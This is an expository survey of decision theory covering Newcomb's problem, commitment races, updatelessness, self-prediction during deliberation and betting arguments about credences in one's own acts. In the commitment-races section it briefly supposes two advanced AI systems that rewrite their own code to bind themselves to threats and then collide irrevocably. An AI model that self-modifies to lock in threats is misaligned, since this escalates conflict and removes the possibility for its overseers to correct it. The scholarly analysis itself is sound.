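Many two-boxers would like agents who follow CDT to get the million, so they would welcome it if the same reasoning worked whenever someone predicts or resembles the agent. Cooper and colleagues investigate whether it does by comparing CDT's recommendations with the best policy. A policy is a rule for choosing, possibly with some randomness, and the best one has the highest expected utility when we take into account how others' behaviour varies with the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the best policy is to take one box.

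They find that CDT always permits the best policy, given suitable beliefs about who one might be, as long as the others' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. But CDT may permit other policies too. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each choose whether to testify against the other. Dorothea's utility is 3 if neither testifies, 5 if only she does, 2 if both do and 0 if only Theodora does. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. Each time, she behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times and then copied the majority choice with probability 5/6.

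Dorothea therefore has credence 6/7 that she is one of six simulations. CDT then permits three policies:

| Dorothea's chance of staying silent | Expected utility of the policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available and the middle one is the worst. Each is permitted because, if Dorothea expects to follow it, no single change of act looks better to her. Self-location beliefs therefore allow a causal decision theorist to follow the best policy, but they don't rule out the others.

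Even this may fail if the others' behaviour can jump. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises, so even the smallest chance of taking both boxes would lose the million. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with jumps, CDT rules out the best policy, whichever reasonable account of self-location it is paired with. They count an account as reasonable, roughly, if an agent following it takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and gives no credence to being in a situation that can't arise.

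### Was the decision already made?

*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) derives one-boxing within CDT without using simulations. Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but came to find something self-pitying in the complaint that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality.

Taking one box happens too late to cause the prediction. But if the decision came before the prediction, it could cause both the prediction and the act. Deciding to take one box would then bring about the million without any backward causation.

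Spohn thinks the toxin puzzle shows this more clearly, because the billionaire explicitly asks for an early decision. An agent who has really decided before midnight also intends not to reopen the question. The scanner detects this, so the agent gets the money and drinks the toxin the next day without further thought. Spohn denies that this turns CDT into EDT. If a gene caused both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself were harmless, he would tell people with the desire to smoke. He would advise against it only if the desire itself caused the cancer, since a rational person would then do better not to have the desire.

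A participant in Newcomb's problem may first hear of it while standing in front of the boxes, which is a difficulty for Spohn's account. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one box all along, just by being rational, and that deliberation reveals the commitment to her. Similarly, most people have never asked whether polar bears live in Africa, but their answer was settled long ago. Spohn admits that it sounds strange to have decided a question one has never considered, and that this may be the weak part of his account.

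Neal replies that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach quite a different conclusion. I find this hard to reject if the participant is still deliberating. If no further thought could change what she takes, her choice was final before she entered the room. If further thought could change it, that thought comes too late to affect the prediction, so the causal argument for taking both boxes applies. Spohn has given a good reason to be the kind of person who takes one box, but that isn't a reason for someone still undecided to take one.

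### Racing to commit

Newcomb's predictor has nothing to gain or lose, but people who predict each other usually have something at stake. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and crashing is worth −10. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10, and swerves.

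Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this gives agents a reason to commit themselves before they have thought enough. He considers agents who care only about the consequences of their acts, not about how a situation arose. Such agents make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves. When two of them meet, whoever commits first can largely control what the other does.

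Thinking longer can then do harm. A driver who works out that the other has already committed will swerve, but one who never thought about it might have committed too, perhaps in time to win. Let p be the chance that the other driver has also committed, and suppose that waiting always means yielding:

| | Other has committed | Other has not committed |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | −10 | 1 |
| Wait and learn more | −1 | −1 |

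Committing blindly has an expected payoff of (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p, which beats −1 whenever p is below 2/11, or about 18%. If both drivers commit with probability 2/11, neither can do better by changing, and they crash about 3% of the time. Each driver then averages −1, the same as by always yielding, because the losses from crashes offset the gains from winning.

Blind commitment is less tempting if waiting is worth more. Suppose drivers who wait can often agree to pass each other safely, so waiting is worth 0 on average. Blind commitment then has the higher expected value only if p is below 1/11.

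Kokotajlo accepts that intelligent agents would weigh the danger, but says the pressure to be first would still push them to commit much sooner than is good for them collectively. In his own example, two advanced AI systems each resolve, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as an unfair demand. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and neither can back down.

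Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. People care about their reputations, and most can't bind themselves irrevocably. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't commit to doing it. Software might be able to bind itself by changing its own code. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he doesn't estimate how often they would occur.

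### Earlier and later without a clock

Which agent is "first" in a commitment race depends on whose choice takes account of the other's, so the first agent need not be the earlier one by the clock. Some writers on decision theory describe this as an order in *logical time*, in which an agent that works out what another will do comes after that other agent. Newcomb's predictor fills the boxes before the participant chooses, but if it does so by working out her decision, it comes after her in logical time.

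*Logical Time*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, compares prediction to time travel. It also describes every game as a repeated game, even one played only once. A player can try to forecast what will happen by considering similar, simpler games, including the same game between players who have had less time to think, and these serve as the earlier rounds. The comparison to time travel becomes awkward when each player predicts the other, as the usual equilibrium analysis in game theory assumes, because each would then have to come after the other.

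In Chicken, coming later is a disadvantage, but only some kinds of thinking move an agent later in the relevant sense. A driver who spends the last ten seconds working out what the other driver will do may discover a reason to swerve. Spending them planning the route home doesn't put the driver at a disadvantage.

### Settling on a policy in advance

An agent could try to protect itself by choosing a complete policy at the start, specifying an act for each thing it might later learn, and never revising it. Such an agent is called *updateless* because it keeps judging policies by its original credences. It would take one box in Newcomb's problem. In Chicken, it could safely study the other driver, since discovering that the driver had committed to going straight wouldn't make it swerve unless its policy already specified swerving in that case.

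Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, agrees that this is the right approach for an agent that wants to do as well as possible by its original credences, but those credences may be bad. Suppose a driver starts with credence 0.05 that the other has committed. Driving straight whatever happens then looks worth 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, and the driver adopts that policy permanently. If half of all opponents have committed and don't back down, the policy is worth −4.5 on average. An agent may even start with credences that make learning about other people look too dangerous, and so never find out that it was wrong. Soto calls these trapped priors, and expects updateless agents in complicated environments to suffer from them and to coordinate badly.

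An agent that adapts to what others do benefits from what it learns, but it also encourages them to exploit it. Refusing to adapt discourages this exploitation but gives up the benefit of learning. Choosing a policy early doesn't remove the trade-off, because the agent still has to decide how much the policy should adapt, and has to do so when it knows least.

A driver can compromise by learning about the other driver but sometimes refusing to yield. If a driver who sees a commitment still goes straight with probability r, committing against that driver has an expected utility of 1 − 11r, which is worse than yielding when r is above 2/11. That deters opponents who foresee the refusals. If an opponent has committed anyway, the driver's expected utility falls from −1 to −1 − 9r, or about −2.6 at the threshold. The driver also has to go straight when swerving would plainly be better, much as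 the person in the toxin puzzle has to drink the toxin after receiving the money.

### A delay before commitments bind

Another proposed remedy changes the rules of the game so that every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, say a minute, during which its maker can withdraw it. Suppose Alice commits to driving straight, and a second later Bob, who hasn't noticed, does the same. Before the minute is up, each submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. Only Bob, who committed second, may make his decision depend on hers, so he can withdraw if she keeps her commitment and keep his own if she doesn't. Alice keeps hers and Bob swerves, so she gets 1 and he gets −1, instead of −10 each.

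The decisions have to be sealed, or the drivers would start competing again, this time to be the first to announce that they won't withdraw. The scheme also needs a record everyone trusts of who committed first, and a way to stop people from making binding commitments elsewhere. Bob might still refuse to withdraw, hoping Alice will lose her nerve.

Even if the scheme works perfectly, it doesn't end the race. Suppose that when both drivers commit, each is equally likely to have been first, so each gets 0 on average. Committing at once is then worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p, which is better than −1 for every p. The delay makes hasty commitments more attractive by making them less dangerous. Its main benefit is that it gives the drivers a minute to notice that their commitments clash and perhaps find a better arrangement, such as both stopping.

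### Telling people what they will do

So far the predictor has kept the prediction secret, and in some cases it has to. If Death had told the man in Damascus which city was in the appointment book, the man would have gone to the other one.

Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, imagines a machine that predicts people's acts with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. Bob is a rebel who won't do something if he sees a prediction that gives it a probability of at least 50%, and will do it if the stated probability is lower. When researchers ask the machine what Bob will do after he sees its answer, it can't give an accurate answer.

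Askell traces the problem to three assumptions that can't all be true:

1. Some process always correctly predicts what any process will do.
2. Some process, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
3. The second process can run using the first one's prediction.

Computer scientists face a similar conflict in the halting problem and give up the first assumption. They accept that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. People usually give up the second assumption when they consider time travellers who set out to kill their own grandfathers, and conclude that the attempt must fail. One could give up the third by supposing that the machine breaks down whenever the researchers try to show Bob its answer, but Askell finds this unsatisfactory because there is no other reason to think it would.

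Neal points out that in Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, a participant might take both boxes on seeing the million and only one on seeing that the second box is empty. The predictor is then wrong whichever choice it predicts. Someone who instead takes one box on seeing the million and both otherwise makes either prediction come true.

Joyce holds that it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" or "I am unlikely to do this" to "I should do this", which suggests that Bob's defiance is irrational. Askell replies that Bob may enjoy defying predictions. What he will enjoy then depends on what the machine predicted, and he can reasonably take that into account.

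Bob is unpredictable partly because he switches abruptly at 50% and never chooses at random. If he instead acted with probability 1 − x whenever the machine announced a probability of x, the machine could announce 50% and be right. Askell therefore limits her claim to agents who don't choose at random. If they are free to respond as Bob does, even someone who knew everything about them and their situation couldn't always predict them. She doesn't find this very worrying, because the prediction in these cases helps to cause the act it is about.

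Bob may never be able to defy his own final prediction about himself, however easily he defied the machine's. This is because, between forming an intention and acting on it, he may be unable to avoid an accurate belief about what he is about to do.

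## Can you be certain what you will do and still be deciding?

Many philosophers think that Bob couldn't be certain what he was about to do before he formed an intention, because someone who is already certain has nothing left to decide. This is the weak form of Levi's thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. (The strong form excludes act credences of any kind.)

### Two standpoints

The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who thought that people can regard an act from two standpoints. From one, the act is an event in nature with causes, and someone who knew enough about a man's character and circumstances could predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse. From the other, Kant held, the man would still be free. Kant applied both standpoints to everyone's acts, and he didn't quite say that acts are unpredictable from the standpoint of freedom. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation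 Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, describes a later view that reserves the standpoint of freedom mainly for the person who is now choosing. On this view, an observer can predict what she will do, but she can't while she deliberates.

Several philosophers have defended versions of the view that you cannot be certain what you will do while still deciding. Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued in 1958 that a man who claims to predict his own acts with certainty from past experience implies that they will be to some degree involuntary. Carl Ginet held that deciding takes a person from uncertainty to a kind of knowledge, so someone who already has that knowledge cannot decide. Alvin Goldman also denied that people can know which option they will take while still deliberating.

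Frederic Schick extended the thesis to later choices, arguing that people can agonise today about what to do next week. Rabinowicz objects with a game. If player X stops at once, both players get 9. If X continues, player Y can stop, which gives both 0, or pass the move back to X. X can then stop, which gives both 0, or continue, which gives both 10. Even if X is sure that Y will pass the move back, his expected payoff from continuing at the start is only 10 times his credence that he will continue at the end, so he needs a credence above 0.9 to do better than stopping. Under Schick's version, he could have a credence of 0.95, but not the certainty that game theorists usually assume. Levi avoids the problem by limiting the thesis to the choice the agent is making now.

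Suppose a woman predicted yesterday, on excellent evidence, what she would choose today. Levi thinks that when she starts deliberating, she has to give up her prediction in order to choose, which is strange if she still remembers the evidence. Rabinowicz suggests a gentler reading, on which the part of her mind that forms beliefs keeps the prediction but the part that makes choices can't use it. The philosopher Howard Sobel remarked to him that if someone interrupts us while we deliberate and asks what we will do, we often find we already have an opinion. That seems true to life, and it suggests that we keep our predictions while we deliberate, even if we aren't aware of them.

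### Levi's version

Rabinowicz states the weak thesis as the claim that a deliberating agent gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, rejects this wording for two reasons. First, an agent can be sure she will take exactly one of her options, and so can give probability 1 to a claim about her own choice, though Levi admits this is a quibble. Second, probability 0 doesn't always mean impossible. If someone tossed a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads would settle at one half with probability 1, yet it is possible that it wouldn't. Likewise, an agent with infinitely many equally likely options would have to give each one probability 0, although she could take any of them.

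Levi therefore requires only that every option be a serious possibility for the agent, meaning that nothing she fully believes rules it out. With only two or three options, the wordings hardly differ. But his version makes clear that someone who is 99% sure she will accept a job can still be deliberating about it, as long as she hasn't ruled out declining.

### What makes an option open?

The weak thesis is attractive because people who deliberate take their options to be open. On one common view, this means they believe nothing has yet determined which option they will take. If that is right, anyone who thinks past events determine every human act contradicts herself whenever she deliberates.

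Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, thinks this requirement is too strong. He imagines a hiker at a fork in the path whose companion asks whether anything will cause him to go one way or the other. The hiker replies that, as far as he can tell, it is entirely up to him. He is saying only that he knows of no causes that settle his choice, not that it has no causes. Kapitan suspects that the common view appeals to people partly because they confuse not believing that something determines their choice with believing that nothing does.

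On Kapitan's own account, an agent takes an option to be open if she presumes two things:

- She would take it if she chose to, and otherwise wouldn't.
- Nothing she believes settles whether she will take it.

Both conditions matter. Nadia is buying ice cream and knows she would eat chocolate if she chose to. But she dislikes the taste and it gives her a rash, and she believes these facts will cause her not to choose it, so chocolate isn't open to her. Suppose an astrologer then convinces her that the stars have already ruled out one of the other 32 flavours, without saying which. On the common view she could no longer deliberate, since she doesn't believe every choice is still undetermined. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, because Nadia still has to pick a flavour and thinking will help her pick a good one.

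Kapitan also describes someone who deliberates despite having a settled belief. Mr Hawkins decides at 10 a.m. to take his son bowling at 3 p.m., and asks his secretary to remind him. At 2:44 p.m., with his mind on business, he starts wondering whether to play golf at 3. He readily accepts the reminder a minute later, which shows that he hadn't abandoned his plan. Kapitan concludes that a deliberator need only *presume* that she doesn't yet believe she will take a particular option. The weak thesis is false if it applies to every belief a person has stored away.

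### Epistemic freedom

The philosopher David Velleman explains the sense of openness without appealing to ignorance. In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes (2016) illustrates Velleman's account with the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Velleman thinks that people want to know what they are doing, which gives them an extra motive to do what they expect to do. If Tamsin's other motives are fairly evenly balanced, this extra motive may be enough to make her do whichever she believes she will do, so either belief would come true if she formed it. Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*, and he identifies her decision with the self-fulfilling belief that she forms.

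On this account, you can be certain what you will do and still be deciding. Velleman compares the agent to a doctor who says where a nurse will take a patient. Even if the doctor has conclusive evidence of where that will be, he would still have been correct if he had named another room, because the nurse would have taken the patient there. Likewise, Tamsin can have conclusive evidence that she will go to bed and still be free to believe that she won't.

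Fernandes objects that a belief isn't justified now just because it would be justified once someone had formed it. For example, Tamsin's son Carlo has noticed that he always gets whatever he expects for Christmas, because his mother finds out and buys it, but this doesn't entitle him to conclude that he is getting a toy bear. Fernandes also points out that Tamsin might believe she will go to bed simply because her partner has said so. That belief may be just as self-fulfilling as a decision, so epistemic freedom isn't unique to decisions. Fernandes prefers to explain the sense of freedom partly by ignorance, as Kapitan does, and keeps Levi's requirement that the options be serious possibilities. In *Freedom, self-prediction, and the possibility of time travel*, she applies a similar requirement to Tim, a time traveler who is certain he will fail to kill his young grandfather. She argues that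 he can't reasonably deliberate about killing him.

These objections count against Velleman's explanation, but they don't show that certainty and deliberation are incompatible.

### Different questions, different reasons

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that you can be certain what you will do and still be deciding, and that philosophers should stop talking about standpoints. She starts from the difference between predicting that you will lose a match and deciding to throw it. Either way, you expect to lose. If you predict that you will lose, you have answered *whether you will* lose, using evidence such as your opponent's strength. If you decide to lose, you have answered *whether to* lose, using whatever you think counts in favour of losing. You can ask the predictive question about anybody, but the practical one only about yourself.

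A prediction cannot take the place of a decision. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who can control your thoughts through a chip in your brain and who tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will walk. But for you to walk intentionally, they still have to make you decide to walk, and you will then decide because something about walking appeals to you, not because of the evidence that you will do it.

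Predictions and decisions still influence each other all the time. You might throw the match to save your strength because you predict that you would lose anyway. Hieronymi thinks that talk of standpoints hides this influence and wrongly suggests that people have to set aside their certainty about an act to decide on it. Her counterexamples are "happy cases", in which people are certain they will do what they think they should. Someone may be sure, for the same reasons as her best friend, that she will marry her partner. It would be unreasonable for her not to decide to marry just because she already knows she will.

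According to Hieronymi, deciding is usually pointless when the outcome is *impervious* to the decision, meaning nothing the agent decides will affect it. Suppose you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a fatal illness, and you can't change those odds. You are uncertain whether you will fall ill, but deciding not to would be absurd. You can only plan around the risk. In the happy cases you are certain, but the outcome still depends on what you decide.

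| | Depends on your decision | Impervious to your decision |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Marrying the partner you know you will marry | Dying some day |
| Uncertain | Which path to take at the fork | Developing the illness |

Deciding makes sense only in the two cases on the left. This also explains Tim's case. He has no use for deliberating about whether his grandfather will die, because he believes every attempt will fail.

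Hieronymi argues that a future can be both open and certain. It has to be open only in the sense that it depends on the decision, so it can be certain if the decision is. The objection that a decision needs two possible futures changes the meaning of "open". A decision answers a yes-or-no question, so both answers must be available in some sense. But people can settle whether twice two is four without seriously entertaining the idea that it isn't, and a parent can decide to comfort a child without picturing a future in which she refuses.

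### Has she already decided?

Defenders of the weak thesis can reasonably reply that the woman who is certain she will marry may be certain only because she has thought about her reasons and made up her mind. Her certainty would then result from her decision, and she would no longer be deliberating. Hieronymi partly agrees, granting that if you predict your choice by going over the considerations that will persuade you, they may well persuade you right then.

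She therefore looks for certainty that comes from somewhere else. Suppose that your best friend, who knows you very well, is confident that you will adopt a child. You trust her and believe that you will. But the decision is momentous, and you don't yet see the reasons for adopting the way she expects you to. As they slowly become clear to you, your trust in her prediction should only grow. It would be odd if you had to suspend that trust to decide.

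In a more fanciful case, you pay the neuroscientists to make you decide to take a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning, before 7:30, you look at the weather and your warm coffee and decide to stay on the couch. You are still confident that the neuroscientists will change your mind, and at 7:30 you think you may as well go. Your certainty that you would walk can't have come from having already decided to, because your latest decision was to stay in.

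These cases are evidence against the view that a deliberator can't confidently believe that she will take a particular option. They are weaker evidence against Levi's view. People who trust a friend's judgement don't usually treat it as infallible, so not adopting may still be a serious possibility for you. The chip can in principle remove that doubt, but Levi would then say that you no longer have two options to choose between. He accepts that people can coherently regard themselves as having only one option, but he thinks a theory of rational choice would be of no use if the options people considered were always the ones they were certain to take.

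Hieronymi seems to be right about what makes deciding pointless, since the genetic case is hopeless even without certainty. Levi's requirement is better understood as a condition for applying decision theory. If an agent gives an option probability 0, the usual formula for a conditional credence, P(K | A) = P(K and A) / P(A), divides by zero. An evidential decision theorist then needs another way to evaluate the option, such as treating conditional credences as basic. CDT doesn't need P(K | A), but under CDT, certainty about choosing one option can give the agent reason to choose another. If the man in Damascus were certain that he would stay, for instance, he would have reason to flee, so his prediction would conflict with his reasons.

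### When is a prediction an excuse?

They also differ in the case of Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in ethics. An editor has invited him to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, but he knows that he puts things off and predicts that he wouldn't write it. Accepting and then not writing it would be worse than declining. May he decline because he predicts that he wouldn't write it?

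White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, agrees with Levi and Joyce that a prediction about the choice you are now making gives you no reason to make it, since you can still make the prediction false. But Procrastinate is predicting a later choice. Berislav Marušić calls it "epistemic evasion" to look to evidence to answer what you will do later when the matter is up to you, since this treats your own act as outside your control. White replies that Procrastinate can admit that he alone will be responsible for not writing, while doubting that any resolution he makes today will last.

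Still, some uses of self-prediction are evasive. White's example is Pierre, whose friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray this one eventually, so he reveals it now, while doing so will make him popular. Another person emails her mother on Mother's Day because she predicts that she would say something cruel on the phone. Both settle for second best, but she is trying to spare her mother's feelings, which is also a reason to call and be kind. Pierre is acting on a desire for popularity that he should have set aside out of loyalty. White concludes that predicting your own failing can't justify acting for reasons that would have been outweighed if you could count on yourself to act well.

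We can apply this to Procrastinate with some invented numbers. Suppose that accepting would mean a weekend of reading for him, whether or not he then wrote anything, and that another reviewer would do a decent job if he declined.

| | Value of the review | Value of a free weekend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept and write | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Decline | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Accept and don't write | 0 | 0 | 0 |

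If his chance of writing the review is p, accepting is worth 10p. To maximise expected utility, he should decline whenever p is below 0.9. White's constraint excludes the value of the free weekend, because a reliable professor would have given it up. Only the 7 then counts in favour of declining, so he may decline only if p is below 0.7. At p = 0.8 he ought to accept, even though declining has the higher expected utility. Defenders of expected utility will call this a flaw in the constraint, while White thinks people shouldn't benefit from their own unreliability.

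Hieronymi agrees that Procrastinate would do better to decline than to accept and only resolve to try harder, since his failure would hurt other people. Best of all, he could make himself more reliable, for instance by betting a colleague that he will finish. But if he accepts and has written nothing by the last evening, he can't use his prediction in place of a decision. If he goes out instead of writing, he will have decided to go out, even if he predicted it long before.

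## Do betting arguments rule out probabilities for your own options?

A woman who is still choosing between a party and an evening at home might say there is a 70% chance that she will go. According to the strong form of the crowding-out thesis, this can't be a credence, because while she is deliberating she has no credence, high or low, that she will go. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi both defended this thesis with arguments about betting. If she had such a credence, it should show in the bets she was willing to make, but bets on one's own present choice are very odd.

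### Betting rates

Suppose a bet costs 90 and pays a stake of 200 if it rains tomorrow. The bet is fair for a person if she is equally willing to buy it and to sell it at that price. Her betting rate for rain is the price of a fair bet divided by its stake, here 90/200 = 0.45. If her credence in rain is also 0.45, the expected utility of buying the bet is 0.45 × 110 + 0.55 × (−90) = 0, and so is the expected utility of selling it. She should want to buy at a lower price and sell at a higher one.

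Frank Ramsey made this connection central to the theory of probability in 1926. As Liu and Price explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), he took a degree of belief to be, roughly, how far a person is prepared to act on the belief, rather than the intensity of a feeling. On this view people bet all the time. Someone who walks to the station is betting that the train will run.

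The method needs some idealisation even for bets on rain. People value a second million less than the first, so the amounts have to be small or stand for utilities. Rabinowicz adds that a stranger who offers you a bet may have seen a forecast that you haven't, so the offer might change your mind about the weather. Theorists therefore imagine a bookmaker with no private information.

### Same ratio, different answer

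In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, Spohn (1977) holds that a good decision model must not contain probabilities for the acts the agent controls. One of his reasons is that a person's willingness to bet on her own act depends only on whether the net gain is large enough to make that act her favourite, not on the ratio of price to stake.

Rabinowicz supplies numbers. Let the party be worth 10 to the woman and staying at home 6, so that staying at home is worse by 4. Someone offers her a bet that she will stay at home:

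| Price | Stake | Price ÷ stake | Net gain if she stays | Staying at home with the bet | Party without the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 2/3 | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 2/3 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

She should take the larger bet and stay at home, but refuse the smaller bet and go to the party. If she had a betting rate for staying at home, she should want both bets when that rate was above 2/3 and neither when it was below. The bet she should accept can even have worse odds than the one she should refuse, by as wide a margin as we like. For example, she should accept a bet that costs 95 and pays 100, which gains her 5, but turn down one that costs 1 and pays 4, which gains her 3. So she has no betting rate for staying at home, and if credences are betting rates, she has no credence that she will stay at home either.

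Rabinowicz objects that this assumes she is certain to stay at home once she has taken the bet. Betting that you will do something isn't the same as deciding to do it. If she buys the larger bet and then goes to the party after all, she ends up with 10 − 10 = 0. Let x be her credence that she would stay at home if she took the bet. Taking it is then worth 11x, which is more than 10 only if x is above 10/11, or about 0.91. (Spohn can allow her this credence, because it is conditional on her taking the bet and the strong thesis concerns only unconditional credences.)

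She could be certain of staying at home if she were certain of her own rationality. But if she can also work out which of her options is rational, she is then certain what she will do, and even the weak thesis rules out such certainty while she is still deliberating. Rabinowicz doubts that Spohn meant to defend the strong thesis by denying the weak one.

### A bet that changes what it measures

Rabinowicz builds a better argument from the same idea. Before anyone mentions a bet, the woman thinks she will probably go to the party. Then someone offers her the larger bet on staying at home. She sees that it would make staying at home her best option, so she expects to take it and stay. The offer alone has raised her credence that she will stay at home. A betting rate is supposed to be a standing disposition to take a bet if someone offers it, so it can't depend on whether anyone does. If credences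 are betting rates, she had no credence about staying at home to begin with.

A bet can change how confident someone is that an event will happen, even when nobody chooses the event. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. But if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would still be struggling to sleep at 5 a.m., and he would be much less confident that he would succeed.

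Rabinowicz objects that this argument would also rule out credences about acts in the distant future. Spohn himself gives the example of saying in advance that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. If someone offered him a bet on his wearing them, with a large enough gain, he would expect to take the bet and wear the shorts. The offer would therefore change his credence, so by the same reasoning he couldn't have had one in the first place.

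In 1977 Spohn said something like this. He took the remark about shorts to mean only that he was unlikely to be in a situation where wearing them would be best, because the temperature probably wouldn't rise above 20°C and nobody was likely to offer him 1,000 marks. This seems forced, since people also predict that they will do things they think unwise. By 1999 Spohn had changed his mind and allowed credences about future acts. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, also concludes that Spohn's principle is better understood as applying to acts the agent can perform now. Levi limits his version in the same way.

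But the argument from changing credences still needs a reason to apply only to present acts. One proposal is to imagine a bet that the bettor forgets. Suppose a bookmaker tells Spohn that Spohn will forget the bet on shorts as soon as he accepts it, and will learn of it again only in spring. The bet can't then give him a motive to wear shorts, so the price he is willing to pay reflects how likely he already thought he was to wear them. This doesn't work for a choice he is making now, because he would choose the bet and the act at the same moment and have no time to forget the bet. Forgettable bets are unrealistic, but betting arguments already assume an unrealistic bookmaker, one who knows nothing that the customer doesn't.

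Rabinowicz agrees that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its present options, but concludes from this only that credences aren't always betting rates. A thermometer that heats the water can't measure how warm the water was, but the water still had a temperature. This comparison is fair if a credence is a state that usually shows itself in betting, since such a state can exist even when betting would disturb it. But if a credence is just a disposition to bet, an agent with no betting rates for its options has no credences about them either.

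Rabinowicz also thinks a suitable arrangement could, in principle, connect act credences with betting after all. The woman promises to buy or sell a bet on staying at home at a fixed price, and the other party will choose which. As long as she has no idea which it will be, the promise gives her no motive either to stay or to go. Suppose the stake is 200 and her credence that she will stay at home is 0.45:

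| Price | Expected utility if she has to buy | Expected utility if she has to sell |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | −10 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | −10 | 10 |

If she judges the promise by the worse of the two expected utilities, she will accept it only at 90, which reveals her credence of 0.45. Rabinowicz admits that this method would hardly ever work in practice, because the slightest hint about which side she would be on would give her a motive again. The method also depends on her using that cautious rule. By Levi's own rule, she should refuse the promise even at 90, since she might lose money.

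### Levi's packages

Levi treats the bet and the act as parts of a single choice, and his argument doesn't depend on the offer changing anyone's mind. His conclusion is about the difference between *available* options, which the agent is free to choose, and *admissible* ones, which the principles of rational choice permit. If the principle is to maximise expected utility, going to the party is admissible and staying at home isn't.

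This time the woman can bet that she will go to the party. The bet costs 5 and pays 5, so the best she can do is break even. She now has four options:

| | Go to the party | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 10 − 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Refuse the bet | 10 | 6 |

Taking the bet and going to the party is as good as any other package, even though the price equals the stake. At any lower price it would be the best package. Levi then reasons as follows:

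1. She should be willing to pay up to the full stake, so her betting rate for going to the party is 5/5 = 1.
2. If her credences are her betting rates, she is certain that she will go, and certain that she won't stay at home.
3. By the weak thesis, an act she is certain she won't perform isn't available to her. Going to the party is therefore her only option.
4. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the available options are always just the admissible ones.
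5. The principles of rational choice then never have anything to rule out.
6. But people use these principles to police their own choices, which is pointless unless some available options are inadmissible. A deliberating agent therefore shouldn't have credences about its options.

Rabinowicz disputes the first step. The woman is willing to take a package that contains the bet, but that doesn't mean she would take the bet by itself. He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist would gladly swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but if he has any doubt that he will swerve, he won't want to accelerate. If the woman considers the bet separately and her credence that she will go is 0.8, a bet that pays 5 is worth only 0.8 × 5 = 4 to her. Her betting rate would then be 0.8, equal to her credence, as one would expect.

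In his 2007 reply, Levi says that this doubt doesn't arise in his case. The woman controls both the bet and the act, so "take the bet and go" is a single option, and she should be certain that she would carry it out if she chose it. She could consider the bet separately only if she didn't control whether she went to the party. If her sister will decide for both of them, for example, the woman can only accept or refuse the bet, and how much she would enjoy the party doesn't affect what the bet is worth. The price she is willing to pay then measures her credence, but she isn't deliberating about whether to go.

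Liu and Price support Levi on this point. They consider an agent who can accept or decline a gamble, such as one on rain that is worth 2 to her. A second gamble pays her 3 if she accepts the rain gamble and costs her 1 if she doesn't. Accepting both is worth 5, accepting only the rain gamble 2, declining both 0, and accepting only the second gamble −1, so she should accept both. Her credence in rain affects these values, but a credence that she will accept the rain gamble would not, because the second gamble is just an extra reward for accepting the first.

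In Ramsey's model, then, the strong thesis is true of present acts. But Liu and Price think it is easy to build a model in which it is false. Suppose a man's phone tracks how likely he is to do various things. If we describe him and his phone as one system, and use the phone's probabilities wherever he has none of his own, that system has credences about what he is deciding to do. So they suspect that people who argue about whether act credences exist are often just using the word "credence" differently.

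### Certainty without knowing which

Levi's argument also requires a lot of the agent. Suppose a man is choosing between two mortgages and is certain he will take the cheaper one, but he hasn't yet worked out which that is. Hájek objects that an agent like this can be sure of choosing rationally while several options remain serious possibilities. The man shouldn't pay the full stake for a bet on which mortgage he will take. We could reply that an ideally rational agent would see the answer at once, but such an agent has no need to deliberate. Hájek remarks that the thesis would then be that rationality crowds out deliberation. He adds that rational people may be unsure of their own rationality, since their evidence for it is rarely conclusive.

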